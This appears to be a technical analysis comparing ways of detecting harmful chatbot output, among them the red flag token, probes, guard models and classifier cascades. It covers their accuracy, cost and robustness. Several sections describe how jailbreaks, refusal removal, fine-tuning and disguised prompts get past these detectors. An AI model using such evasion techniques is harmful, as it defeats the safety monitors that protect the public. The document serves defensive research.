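The partly retrained version of the classifier branches off from the answering model near the end. The branch uses the hidden states that the answering model has already computed, and only its last layer or last few layers have new weights. It reads the same kind of question and completes it with "harmful" or "not". The answering model's weights stay the same, so the branch can't affect its answers.

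#### What they found

Cunningham and colleagues tested the detectors on about 4,000 transformed versions of dangerous biology questions and 2,500 prompts that human attackers had used to get harmful answers from a model. Many of the harmless test prompts sound dangerous, so the false positive rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use.

The comparison summarises accuracy as the average true positive rate over logarithmically spaced false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. The range from 0.1% to 1% therefore counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. For example, a detector with a true positive rate of 40% in the lower range and 80% in the upper range would score 60%. With linear spacing, it would score about 76%, because the lower range makes up less than a tenth of the full range.

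The branch with one retrained layer performed about as well as the separate guard with 25% overhead, or slightly better. The moving-average and suffix probes performed better than the guard with 2% overhead but worse than the one with 9%. The mean probe performed worse than the smallest guard. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one did not clearly improve performance.

These results support one of the main ideas behind the red flag token, that a large model already computes most of what a harm detector needs. A classifier head can read any layer, while the flag depends on the final hidden state. The flag may lose little accuracy from this, because Cunningham and colleagues found in early experiments that linear probes worked about equally well right up to the final layer.

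Like the token method, the successful branch predicts a word, but it does so outside the conversation, which it leaves unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues decided against training the main model itself to classify because this could harm the model's other abilities, make the detector harder to patch and complicate an already complex training process. A removable LoRA module partly addresses these concerns, but while attached, it alters the model that responds to the user, whereas the branch never alters that model.

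Testing a detector only on data like its training set can hide how well it handles unfamiliar prompts. On held-out data of this kind, the partly retrained classifiers had much higher losses than fully trained models that performed equally well on the final test. Cunningham and colleagues think the larger underlying model helped the partly retrained classifiers cope with unfamiliar prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues took both their training and test prompts from HarmBench, so their results are weaker evidence of how their method handles unfamiliar kinds of request than a test on another collection would be.

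The study's findings apply only partly to a red flag token. All the detectors judged prompts alone, whereas the token's main purpose is to monitor the reply. The study also covered only one kind of harm. The human attackers were targeting other models and defences and didn't know about the probes, so the results don't show how well the detectors would work against someone trying to fool them.

### Reading harm from the first word

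Before a model writes its reply, its probabilities for the first token can help show whether the prompt is harmful. For example, "Sure" may be likely after a request for a cake recipe, while a request for a nerve gas recipe should raise the probability of "Sorry". *Toxicity Detection for Free* uses these first-token scores to build a detector called MULI. Among methods that don't train the answering model, MULI is the most similar to the red flag token.

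On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts labeled for toxicity, MULI caught 42.54% of toxic prompts and Llama Guard caught 5.25%, both at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If these rates held for 100,000 requests, 100 of them toxic, each detector would raise about 100 false alarms. MULI would correctly flag about 43 requests and Llama Guard about five, so about 30% of MULI's flags would be correct, compared with about 5% of Llama Guard's.

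Some of that gap may exist because Llama Guard follows Meta's own categories, and a prompt can be toxic by ToxicChat's standard without fitting any of them. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a dedicated guard must be more accurate than a signal from the answering model that takes little compute, especially at a low false positive rate.

A simple detector of this kind is closely related to a classifier head. If it gives each ordinary token *j* a weight $a_j$ and adds up the weighted logits, the score is

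$$\sum_j a_j z_j = \sum_j a_j (u_j \cdot h) = \Big(\sum_j a_j u_j\Big) \cdot h.$$

The result is a linear head on the final hidden state, with weights that are a combination of the model's word vectors. The red flag token has its own logit for the same purpose, which the model has to learn to use during flag training.

First-token scores are therefore a natural baseline for a flag that the model can raise right after the prompt. If the trained flag were no better than a weighted sum of ordinary logits from the original model, there would be no reason to retrain the model for screening prompts. The flag could still be useful during the reply, because first-token scores can't reflect anything the model writes later. First-token scores also depend on how likely the model is to refuse, so a jailbreak that makes it more likely to comply may hide the signal the detector uses, though this depends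 on how the developer chose the weights.

### Specialised detectors and general models

A small specialised detector may do its narrow task well and still miss a harmful request that is stated plainly. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports very low detection rates for most of the specialised systems tested in BELLS, an evaluation of systems that supervise language models. On direct prompts about topics such as malware and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught nothing in some categories.

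Some systems recognised a request as harmful only if it came inside a jailbreak, and often missed direct questions such as how to make a bomb. A detector could behave this way if it had learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak, such as elaborate role-play, but not what the user was asking for. Some products may be intended to detect only jailbreaks, but they would poorly protect an operator who needed to block dangerous instructions.

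Llama Guard, itself a fine-tuned language model, did worse than every general language model used as a detector in the BELLS evaluation. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues found that a single layer on a very large model can match a complete guard model a quarter of that model's size. In both cases, the ability of the model that reads the text seems to matter more than whether it has a specialised output.

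This is encouraging for the red flag token only if the answering model is strong. A flag in a large chatbot could draw on that model's understanding of chemistry, fiction and foreign languages. Xhonneux and colleagues tested much smaller models, and a flag in Llama 3.2 3B has no obvious advantage over a separate guard with 8 billion parameters. An operator with a small answering model might get better detection by spending more on the guard than on the chatbot.

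The BELLS result may also partly reflect how much computation each system uses, since general models are often larger than specialised detectors. Artificial Analysis included two general models, both from OpenAI's open gpt-oss family, in its own comparison by writing a classification prompt for them, and it calls this part exploratory. A different prompt could change the models' verdicts and might move them up or down the ranking.

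### What each detector costs to run

A language model's computation per token grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. A guard with 0.8 billion parameters would therefore add about 27% to the computation of a chatbot with 3 billion, but less than 1% to that of a chatbot with 100 billion. A red flag token saves the largest share of computation for small chatbots like the ones that Xhonneux and colleagues tested. For a very large chatbot, accuracy is a stronger reason than saved computation to use the model's own states.

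Cunningham and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter the inputs and outputs of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet would add about 25% to the compute required. By their estimates, the moving-average probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the answering model, the suffix probe 3% and the single retrained layer 4.25%. The figures for the moving-average probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, because the real values depend on details of the model that Anthropic keeps confidential.

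The red flag token itself needs no extra computation, as Xhonneux and colleagues claim, but only if the operator merges the LoRA module into the model's weights. If the module stays separate, which makes it easier to remove, its two narrow matrices add about 6% to the computation for a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix. An operator who wants to switch flagging on and off for different users may accept the extra computation.

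Besides requiring computation, a guard that reads only finished replies adds delay, as a closing tag does. At 50 tokens per second, the user would wait six seconds for the first word of a 300-token reply, plus the time the guard takes to classify it.

A streaming guard that runs as a separate model has to process each token after the chatbot produces it, so its verdict lags by at least one step of the guard's computation. A probe on the chatbot itself, or a red flag token, avoids this delay because the verdict comes from the same computation that produces the text. For prompts, a separate guard can be just as quick. It can process the prompt at the same time as the chatbot, and if it is much smaller, it should finish before the chatbot produces its first word.

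Methods that add a question at the end are harder to use during a reply, because the question has to follow the latest token and the model must process it again at every check. With a 30-token question, checking after each token of a 300-token reply adds 9,000 tokens, or 30 times the length of the reply. Checking every 50 tokens would add only 180 but leave gaps of a second between checks. The single retrained layer from Cunningham and colleagues used such a question, so it might not need as little compute for continuous monitoring as it did for prompts. A developer might be able to train a version without the question, but it would lose an unknown amount of accuracy.

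Long conversations also take up memory. Many language models store information about every earlier token to use when processing later ones, and a separate guard of this type needs its own store for each conversation. Lenin and colleagues chose a model in which 18 layers instead pass a fixed-size state from token to token, so those layers need the same amount of memory however long the reply becomes. A red flag token or a probe uses the answering model's existing store.

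### Changing what counts as harmful

A content policy may change because a company decides to let professional customers ask detailed questions about computer security, or because a new law forbids another category of content. The work needed to update the system depends on where it stores its definition of harm.

In principle, a guard that reads its policy as text is the simplest to update, because the operator edits the policy and tests the guard on new examples. Lenin and colleagues give their guard a paragraph of definitions and a list of 27 categories. The definitions count refusals, warnings and academic discussion as safe, and practical help with causing harm as unsafe, even if the reply begins with a refusal. This policy is far more specific than that of a red flag token, which the model has to infer from examples.

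Editing the paragraph may not be enough, however. A guard trained on only one policy may not learn to rely on the policy's wording, and may keep applying the old rules after an edit. The operator would then have to retrain it. This is easier than retraining the chatbot, because the operator doesn't have to check that the guard can still do unrelated tasks, such as writing good poems or solving equations. The same guard can also serve several chatbots.

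A probe is probably the easiest detector to replace. With new labels, the developer can fit new weights to stored hidden states without changing the chatbot. But a probe is fitted to one version of one model, so a new chatbot needs a new probe even if the policy stays the same.

Like a probe, a red flag token depends on a particular model, but it also requires extra checks because it changes that model. For a new policy, the developer has to assemble new harmful and harmless replies, retrain the module, reset the threshold, and test the chatbot's ordinary abilities again. An operator with five chatbots would do this five times, although it could reuse the data. Moving a module between related models might save some of the training, but not the tests.

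The table compares the methods on these points. It gives added computation as a percentage of the answering model's own computation. The accuracy figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Detector | Evidence on accuracy | Delay | Added computation | Retrain the main model? | Updating the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red flag token | No direct test against a guard or head in the July 2025 version | None for the verdict itself | None if the operator merges the module | Yes | New data and module, then new threshold and ability tests for each chatbot |
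| Guard that writes a verdict on finished replies | Llama Guard caught 5.25% of toxic items at 0.1% false positives in *Toxicity Detection for Free* | The whole reply, plus the verdict | A second model, about 25% in one example from Cunningham and colleagues | No | Edit the written policy and test it; retrain the guard if it ignores the edit |
| Head on a separate streaming model | Needs a comparison with a written verdict on the same text | At least one step of the guard | A second model, from under 1% to over 25% depending on relative size | No | Retrain the guard or its head |
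| Moving-average probe on the main model | Between guards costing 2% and 9%, on prompts about biological weapons | None | About 0.1% (illustrative) | No | Fit new probe weights |
| One retrained layer on a side branch | About equal to a guard costing 25%, on the same prompts | Time to process the added question | About 4% (illustrative) | No | Retrain the layer |
| First-token scores (MULI) | 42.54% of toxic items at 0.1% false positives | None, but covers only the prompt | Very little | No | Fit new weights to the scores |

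## Testing the detector against attackers

A red flag token can protect the public only while the provider runs the model and sees its output first. People who have the weights can ignore the flag or detach the LoRA module. A guard model wouldn't help either, because they have no reason to run it. The relevant attackers are therefore people who use the model through a website or API, and their options depend on what the provider allows.

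The attackers include customers of a fine-tuning service and users with black-box or grey-box access. A customer can change the model's weights without seeing them, and defenders have less experience with this kind of access. In older research on image classifiers, the strongest attackers could usually read the weights but not change them.

An attacker may also know only part of the system. If a provider adds a private flag module to an open model, an attacker can study the open weights to find prompts that get a harmful answer, but can't calculate how those prompts affect the flag. Keeping the module private gives some protection, but the training method is public and an attacker could learn a lot from a similar module. A careful test should therefore assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

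### The February tests

In the February 2025 version of their paper, Xhonneux and colleagues tested Llama, Mistral and Phi on 159 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 159 harmless ones. They compared each flag-trained model with the original model, one trained with CAT and one trained to put the flag at a fixed position. An attack failed if the model refused or the flag probability exceeded the threshold.

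CAT, or continuous adversarial training, attacks a model during training so that it learns to refuse even under attack. Searching for attack prompts made of real words is too slow to repeat at every training step, so CAT makes small changes to the vectors that represent the words, which takes far less computation. It also trains the model on ordinary tasks to preserve its usefulness. Xhonneux, Schwinn and Gidel had developed CAT earlier with two other researchers, so they knew the method well and were less likely to tune it poorly than an unfamiliar baseline.

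For Llama, all the methods scored about the same on useful tasks. This makes the comparison fairer, because a model can resist more attacks by refusing more requests.

| Attack | Access it assumes | Outcome for the flag-trained models in February |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Grey-box | Failed almost completely on all three |
| Pre-filling | Grey-box | Failed almost completely on all three |
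| Refusal removal | White-box | Failed on Llama, succeeded on Mistral and Phi |
| Internal-state attack | White-box | Hard to interpret on Llama, succeeded on Mistral |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Fine-tuning service | The flag still detected harm on Llama, at some cost in false alarms |

Because there are few prompts, the rate of missed attacks is as uncertain as the false positive rate, and small differences between methods are hard to interpret.

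### What the flag adds to refusals

The defence success rate combines two safeguards. If the model refuses a share *R* of attacks, and the flag catches a share *F* of the attacks it doesn't refuse, the rate is

$$D = R + (1 - R)\,F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F = \frac{D - R}{1 - R}.$$

Suppose two models both have a defence success rate of 98%. The first refuses 30% of the attacks, so its flag catches 97% of the rest. The second refuses 95%, so its flag catches only 60% of the rest. The second model has a much weaker detector, but the overall rate does not show this.

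Xhonneux and colleagues compared the flag-trained models with the originals and found that the flag caught harmful replies that the models did not refuse. This comparison measures the flag's contribution accurately only if flag training left the refusal rate unchanged. Counting refusals and flags separately in the flag-trained model would be more direct.

*Toward Meaningful Progress in Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* (2025) describes a similar problem across the field, which it says risks "treading water", with much effort but little real progress. Earlier robustness research usually had a clear objective, such as classifying an image correctly, along with standard datasets and agreed limits on how far an attacker could alter the input. Work on language models mixes robustness with the broader aim of making a model behave well.

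In October 2025, Xhonneux and colleagues argued that a flag is easier to evaluate than a refusal written in ordinary language, because no person or language model has to judge the answer. This is true for checking whether the model raised a flag, but someone still has to judge whether the reply was harmful, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write nonsense. A test that counted every unflagged reply as a successful attack would penalize the detector for not flagging nonsense.

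The paper's own harmfulness check uses a judge model to decide whether a response is "the start of a harmful answer". A reply that opens with an offer to help could therefore count as harmful even if the instructions that followed would have been useless. This probably overstates attack success for every method in the comparison.

### Repeated sampling and pre-filling

Repeated sampling exploits the randomness in a model's replies. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, someone who asks 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. A flag that independently catches 97% of those answers would cut the chance to about 7%.

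The red flag token may hold up better than a refusal when an attacker repeats the same request. Sampling again can get past a refusal by luck, but the flag's probability immediately after the prompt depends only on the prompt. If that probability is above the threshold once, it will be above it on every attempt.

Failed attempts also give the provider evidence of an attack. If each harmful reply has a 97% chance of being flagged, and the provider closes an account after three flagged replies, the attacker's chance of getting an unflagged harmful reply before the account is closed is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%. Refusals are weaker evidence because models also refuse many innocent requests.

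In tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, the red flag token had its clearest advantage over CAT against pre-filling attacks. On Llama, CAT was significantly weaker against these attacks, although the two methods had similar effects on useful tasks. This makes sense, because the flag can still appear after the point where a refusal normally would.

The fixed-position flag performed about as well as the movable one against both sampling and pre-filling. In these attacks the harmful request is usually undisguised in the prompt, so a detector could do well by judging the prompt alone. The tests are therefore weak evidence for the movable flag's main advantage, which is that it can react to harm that appears only in the reply. Matched pairs, like those from Lenin and colleagues, would test that ability more directly.

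Xhonneux and colleagues also say their experiments show that a token used only at the beginning of an answer is "significantly less efficient" at detecting harm. The evidence for this comes mainly from the fine-tuning tests. The sampling and pre-filling results don't support such a strong claim.

### Attacks with access to the weights

Refusal removal changes a model's internal states so that it largely stops refusing. On Llama, the attack did not stop the flag from appearing, so the flag can't depend only on the model's tendency to refuse. The same attack succeeded on Mistral and Phi. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the attack's many settings or from the original models' different safety properties. Mistral's higher threshold and Phi's slower training might also have contributed.

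The flag did significantly better than CAT against refusal removal on Llama, but the test favoured the flag in one respect. Xhonneux and colleagues had generated the harmful training replies with a model whose refusals they had disabled in the same way, so the replies in the test may have resembled the training data. The flag might be less reliable on harmful text from other jailbreaks.

The attack altered the model's internal states, making them less like those in which it had learned to flag harmful text. A developer could prepare the model for this by removing the refusal signal during part of the flag training. Similar training has made refusals more robust in three other models.

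The internal-state attack is more powerful because it changes the vectors that represent the prompt and isn't limited to real words. After the attack, Llama often wrote incoherent text, which a detector need not flag, so the result is difficult to interpret. Mistral wrote coherent answers, and the attack succeeded. The fixed-position flag did slightly worse than the movable one.

This attack aimed to make the model comply. It did not try to keep the flag probability low, so it was not an adaptive attack on the detector. That makes its success on Mistral a worse sign for the method, because the flag failed without being targeted. An attack that pursued both goals might do even better.

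Although Xhonneux and colleagues ran these white-box attacks only as a check on the worst case, the results can also provide evidence about attacks through ordinary text. Every text prompt corresponds to a sequence of vectors, so the internal-state attack searches a space that includes all text prompts of the same length and many other inputs. If a perfect search of that space found nothing, no text prompt of that length would work. Real searches are far from perfect, so a failed attack on Llama doesn't prove that no text prompt could succeed.

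### The attacks added in July

In February 2025, Xhonneux and colleagues left GCG out of their tests because it couldn't break original models such as Llama 3.2 3B. They added it in July, along with PAIR. GCG assumes white-box access, although a string found on one model sometimes works on another. PAIR needs only black-box access and uses a second language model to rewrite unsuccessful prompts. The rewritten prompts stay readable.

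If the original model rarely answers GCG attacks, a high defence success rate against GCG is little evidence that the flag works. If the model refuses every attack, *R* is 1 and the formula for *F* becomes zero divided by zero, so the test can't measure the detector at all. Attacks that usually defeat the original model are more informative because they give the flag many harmful replies to catch.

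The standard forms of GCG and PAIR are also designed only to make the model comply. They broaden the range of prompts in the tests, but they don't show what would happen if an attacker also tried to avoid the flag. This is the most important missing test, because published defences often weaken against attacks designed specifically for them. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on their backtracking models, but it was too weak to establish how robust those models were.

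### One network or two

An attacker facing a red flag token needs an input that makes a single network write the harmful content while keeping the flag probability below the threshold at every position. With a guard model, the input must make the answering model write the content, and a different network must classify the resulting conversation as safe. There are reasonable arguments for either task being harder.

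#### Why the token might be harder to fool

The answering model has to represent dangerous information well enough to write it. If the flag depends on those same representations, suppressing the flag could also make the instructions vague or incorrect. An attacker might then be unable to get a useful answer without triggering the flag.

A large chatbot may also be able to write in a code or a rare language that a small guard can't read. The guard might pass a harmful reply because it looks like meaningless text. A flag could use the chatbot's own understanding of the reply, but only if the model has learned in training to use the flag in unfamiliar forms of writing.

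#### Why the guard might be harder to fool

With a red flag token, the same model writes the answer and raises the flag, so an attacker has only one set of weights to study. A jailbreak that gets the model to answer a harmful request may also stop it from raising the flag. A separate classifier has its own weights and training data, and the provider can keep both secret. The provider can also update the classifier regularly without affecting the chatbot, which makes it harder for an attacker to reuse an attack that worked before.

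A provider can give the guard only the chatbot's reply, so that a jailbreak prompt can influence the guard only through the words it causes the chatbot to write. This makes a direct attack on the guard harder, but the guard loses useful context. For example, a list of chemicals might look harmless without the user's question.

If the chatbot and the guard fail independently, an attack's chance of success is the product of their failure rates. For example, if 20% of attacks get a harmful answer and the guard misses 10% of those answers, 2% of attacks succeed. The real benefit may be smaller, because their errors can be correlated.

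#### How closely the flag is tied to the content

The first argument for the token depends on how hard it is to separate the flag from the harmful answer inside the model. The mathematics of the final layer doesn't prevent this separation. The flag's logit is $u_{\text{rf}} \cdot h$, so moving the hidden state *h* in the direction opposite to $u_{\text{rf}}$ lowers that logit. The effect of the same change on another token's logit depends on how closely that token's vector aligns with $u_{\text{rf}}$.

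If the flag starts with a probability of 0.5 and its logit falls by 6.9, its probability drops to about 0.001. If another token's vector has the same length as the flag's and a cosine similarity of 0.02 with it, that token's logit falls by only 0.14. Two random directions in about 3,000 dimensions, the size of the hidden state in Llama 3.2 3B, are typically about this close to perpendicular. The flag's probability could therefore fall to nearly zero with little effect on the next word.

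This calculation describes a direct change to the final hidden state, which requires access to the weights. An attacker who can only write prompts is limited to the hidden states that text can produce, and in those states harmful answers may be much more tightly linked to the flag. The calculation also assumes that the token vectors behave like random vectors, but they are learned in training. Still, it shows that putting the detector in the same network doesn't guarantee that answering and avoiding detection will conflict.

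A linear head on the answering model has the same weakness, because its score also depends on one direction in a hidden state. A guard with many layers of its own is less exposed to this problem, although attackers may find other ways to fool it.

An experiment could test these arguments by attacking a red flag token and a guard with the same data, false positive rate and amount of computation for the attacker. It should measure how much computation the attacker needs to get past each detector half of the time. Until someone runs this test, a provider has some reason to favour the token if its chatbot is strong and its guard is much weaker, and some reason to favour the guard if it can run a strong one and keep it secret.

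### Red-teaming a separate classifier

The tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are much closer to an adaptive attack than the published tests of the red flag token. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe separate classifiers for prompts and replies. They used a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution, to guide how they created the training examples. The reply classifier checks the text as the chatbot writes it, so it can stop an answer partway through.

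Anthropic invited outside red-teamers to attack an early version of its detector. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, nobody found one that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. The early version was impractical, though, because it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power.

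Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version and tested it with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. By the calculation used above for the flag, they stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

The improved classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was about 19 conversations in Anthropic's sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. At the same rate, a service with 100,000 conversations a day would refuse about 380 more of them.

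The red flag tests are too small to measure a false positive rate as low as 0.38%. A detector with that rate would have a 55% chance of raising no false alarms on 159 harmless prompts.

Anthropic later opened the improved system to the public for about a week. It reported that 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking it and that four of them passed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak. This qualifies the earlier result, because people who knew they were facing a classifier could get past the practical version.

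These results show how much human effort a practical separate classifier can withstand. The published results for the red flag token include no similar test, so a provider can't assume that the token would hold up as well. The comparison doesn't show that separate classifiers are inherently more robust, because Anthropic was protecting a much stronger chatbot, focused on a narrower range of harm and spent far more on testing.

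### When a customer changes the model

Many providers let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. A law firm might train it to write contracts, but another customer could train it to answer harmful requests. The provider still runs the model and sees its output, so a flag can be useful if the detector still works after the training.

Xhonneux and colleagues attach the safety LoRA module after the customer has finished. The customer's training can't directly alter the module, because it isn't part of the model yet. If $W_0$ is an original weight matrix, *A* is the customer's change and *S* is the change stored in the safety module, the final weights are

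$$W = W_0 + A + mS,$$

where *m* is the number of times the provider applies the module. Most defences against harmful fine-tuning work differently. One restricts how much a customer can change the beginning of the model's replies. Another prepares the model in advance by disturbing its weights during safety training.

The module may not work when it is added after the customer's training. It was trained to flag harm in a model with weights $W_0$, but the customer's training changes the weights to $W_0 + A$, which may change the internal states that the module depends on. Applying the module twice strengthens its effect, but may also strengthen its mistakes and disrupt ordinary answers.

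#### The trade-off after harmful training

Xhonneux and colleagues ran the attack on Llama, attached the module and measured the highest flag probability in each reply. They then varied the threshold to plot true positive rates against false positive rates. A provider can choose any point on the resulting curve.

The movable flag still detected harmful replies after the attack, and its curve was much better than the fixed-position flag's. Applying the fixed-position module more than once didn't help. Fine-tuning may be especially damaging to a fixed flag because it changes how the model begins harmful replies, which is where the flag should appear. The movable flag has many more chances to appear later in the reply. However, the two versions also had different training objectives, so position may not explain the whole difference.

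CAT also made the attacked model considerably safer. It has no flag threshold to adjust, so each version gives only one combination of safety and wrongful refusals. Applying the CAT module twice instead of once gave a different combination. A provider can choose only among these few options, while the red flag module allows finer control.

Xhonneux and colleagues also applied both modules together. CAT can make the model refuse more harmful requests, and the flag can detect some of those it still answers. They found the combination was robust and kept the adjustable threshold. For a provider that offers fine-tuning, using both modules is probably better than using either alone, as long as the combined changes don't noticeably reduce the quality of ordinary answers.

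Each customer's training can shift the flag probability, so a threshold that works for one model may be too strict or too lenient for another. The provider can estimate the false positive rate from each model's harmless replies, but it will usually have few harmful replies from that model to test whether detection still works.

The attack also doesn't show what happens if a customer expects the module. A customer who trained a model both to comply and to weaken a flag added later would be a stronger opponent than one who trained it only to comply. The provider's secrecy about the module would make such training harder, but the February tests can't show by how much.

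#### Ordinary customers

A safety module is useful only if legitimate customers keep the benefits of their training. In the GSM8K test described earlier, attaching the module once or twice left Llama's score within two percentage points of the 61.0% it reached without the module. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one task and one training pass, and the mathematics training used a LoRA module of rank 64, half the rank of the safety module. A customer who trained for longer or updated every weight might see more interference.

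#### What happens to a separate detector

A separate guard model avoids most of these problems. Fine-tuning the chatbot leaves the guard's weights unchanged, so the provider doesn't have to attach a safety module or check whether it damages the customer's work. A linear probe on the chatbot doesn't have this advantage, because fine-tuning can change the hidden states that the probe uses.

Xhonneux and colleagues argue that classifiers alone are often insufficient against harmful fine-tuning, citing research in which harmful training data gets past a moderation model. That is a reason not to rely on screening the customer's data before training. But a guard that checks the chatbot's replies after training can still catch harmful answers, even if the training data looked acceptable.

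Fine-tuning can make harmful replies harder for the guard to detect by changing how the chatbot writes. For example, a customer could teach the chatbot a private vocabulary, and a guard trained on ordinary language might miss a harmful reply written in it. The provider therefore still has to test the guard on text from customized models, even though it doesn't have to retrain the guard for each one.

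## Combining the token with a separate classifier

A provider can run a red flag token and a guard model together, which helps most if they miss different harmful replies. In the abstracts of their February 2025 paper and its workshop version, Xhonneux and colleagues claim that combining the token with a classifier reduces correlated failures. Neither the February nor the July version reports an experiment on this. The October abstract no longer mentions correlated failures. It calls the token "orthogonal and complementary" to safety classifiers but describes no test of the two together.

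They didn't test the flag together with a guard. Their closest experiment combined the flag with CAT, which has no detector, so the results can't show whether a flag and a guard miss the same replies.

### How much a second detector adds

Suppose a flag and a guard each miss 10% of harmful replies, and the software stops a reply if either detector fires. A harmful reply gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, this happens 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. For miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ with correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

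$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

If the two detectors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second detector then catches 45% of the first one's misses, compared with 90% if the errors are independent.

Using both detectors also increases false alarms. If each flags 1% of harmless replies and their errors are independent, together they flag 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. Correlated errors make the combined rate lower, because the two detectors often flag the same harmless replies.

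| Rule for stopping a reply | Harmful replies missed, independent errors | Harmful replies missed, correlation 0.5 | Harmless replies stopped, independent errors | Harmless replies stopped, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single detector fires | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two fires | 1% | 5.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Both fire | 19% | 14.5% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Part of the gain from the "either" rule comes from flagging more replies. For a fair comparison with a single detector, the operator should raise both thresholds until the combined false positive rate is back to 1%. Suppose this raises each detector's miss rate to 14%. The pair would then miss 2% of harmful replies if the detectors' errors were independent, but 8% if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, which is hardly better than a single detector.

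### Why detectors miss the same replies

Two detectors trained on the same data tend to have the same gaps. If that data contains no harmful requests in Swahili, both detectors may miss them. Detectors built from the same base model, such as the same version of Llama, also start with the same weaknesses, for example in chemistry or rare languages.

Shared labels can be worse because they may hide what the detectors miss. A labeller who marks every recipe in a short story as harmless teaches both detectors to ignore such recipes. If the same person also labels the test set, these misses won't count as errors.

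Some attacks are also harder than others for any detector. Suppose 90% of attacks are plain requests, of which each detector misses 5%, and 10% are in cipher, of which each misses 55%. Each detector misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or about 3.3%, of all attacks. The correlation between their errors is then 0.25, and it would rise if attackers noticed the weakness and a larger minority of them used ciphers.

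A provider can reduce the overlap in errors by choosing a guard from a different model family and training it on separately collected and labelled data. The red flag token and the guard may still make the same errors if they learn from the same examples.

### Measuring the overlap

To measure the correlation, a developer needs harmful replies from attacks that neither detector saw in training. The developer sets both thresholds on harmless traffic, runs both detectors on every harmful reply, and counts how many each one misses and how many both miss.

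Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful replies, the flag misses 100, the guard misses 100, and both miss 40. If their errors were independent, both would miss about ten. The correlation between their errors is (0.04 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.33. The conditional miss rate is easier to interpret. The guard misses 40% of the replies that the flag misses, compared with 10% of all harmful replies.

Small test sets can't measure the correlation between two detectors' errors well. The February tests used 159 prompts. If every prompt produced a harmful reply and each detector missed 10% of them, both detectors would miss the same reply about 1.6 times on average if their errors were independent, and 8.7 times if the correlation were 0.5. The developer could probably tell these two cases apart but couldn't estimate values in between precisely. Adding a hundred variants of one jailbreak wouldn't help much, because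 they are likely to succeed or fail together.

The developer should also run adaptive attacks against the two detectors together.

### Sending only suspicious replies to the guard

In a cascade, a cheap first detector checks everything and passes suspicious replies to a costlier second one. If the first stage adds a share $c_1$ to the chatbot's computation, the second adds $c_2$ when it runs, and a share *q* of the traffic reaches it, the average overhead is

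$$c_1 + q\,c_2.$$

A red flag token adds no computation once the operator merges its module into the model. If the token triggers a guard on 5% of conversations, and the guard adds 25% to the computation for each, the average overhead is 1.25%. This assumes that the flagged conversations are average in length. If they contained 20% of all the text, the overhead would be about 5%.

The saving comes with more missed harmful replies, because the guard never checks the ones the flag misses. If the flag misses 4% of harmful replies, even a perfect guard can't bring the total below 4%. If the guard independently misses 10% of the harmful replies it receives, the cascade misses 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.10, or 13.6%, compared with 10% when the guard alone checks every reply.

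A simple cascade therefore follows the "both" rule in the table. It reduces computation and false alarms but increases misses. Correlated misses matter less here, because when the flag fails to pass on a reply that the guard would also have missed, nothing extra is lost. So the argument from correlated failures supports running both detectors on every reply but gives little support to using the flag as a filter for the guard.

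The operator can look for harmful replies that the flag missed by also sending the guard a random sample of unflagged replies. A 1% sample would add about 0.24% to the computation. But if 100,000 replies a day included ten harmful ones that the flag missed, the sample would contain one of them only about every ten days.

### Anthropic's cascade

The best recent evidence on such systems comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's successor to its 2025 Constitutional Classifiers. The researchers first looked for attacks that got past the earlier classifiers, which read prompts and replies separately. Some attackers scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asked the chatbot to reassemble it. Others had the chatbot refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", which looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see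 the prompt.

These disguises made the chatbot less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The large difference between the two attacks suggests that an attacker might find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the earlier pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It was more robust but used 50% more compute. They then built a cascade in which a small model passed about 10% of traffic to a model roughly three times its size. The small model still accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute because it read all the traffic, so saving much more required a first stage that used far less compute.

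#### The probe

For that first stage they used a linear probe on the chatbot's own hidden states, which adds almost no computation. It reads all the layers, and its accuracy fell when they gave it fewer. Two changes to its training made a large difference. They averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens, and they weighted the loss at each position *t* by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)},$$

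where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ.

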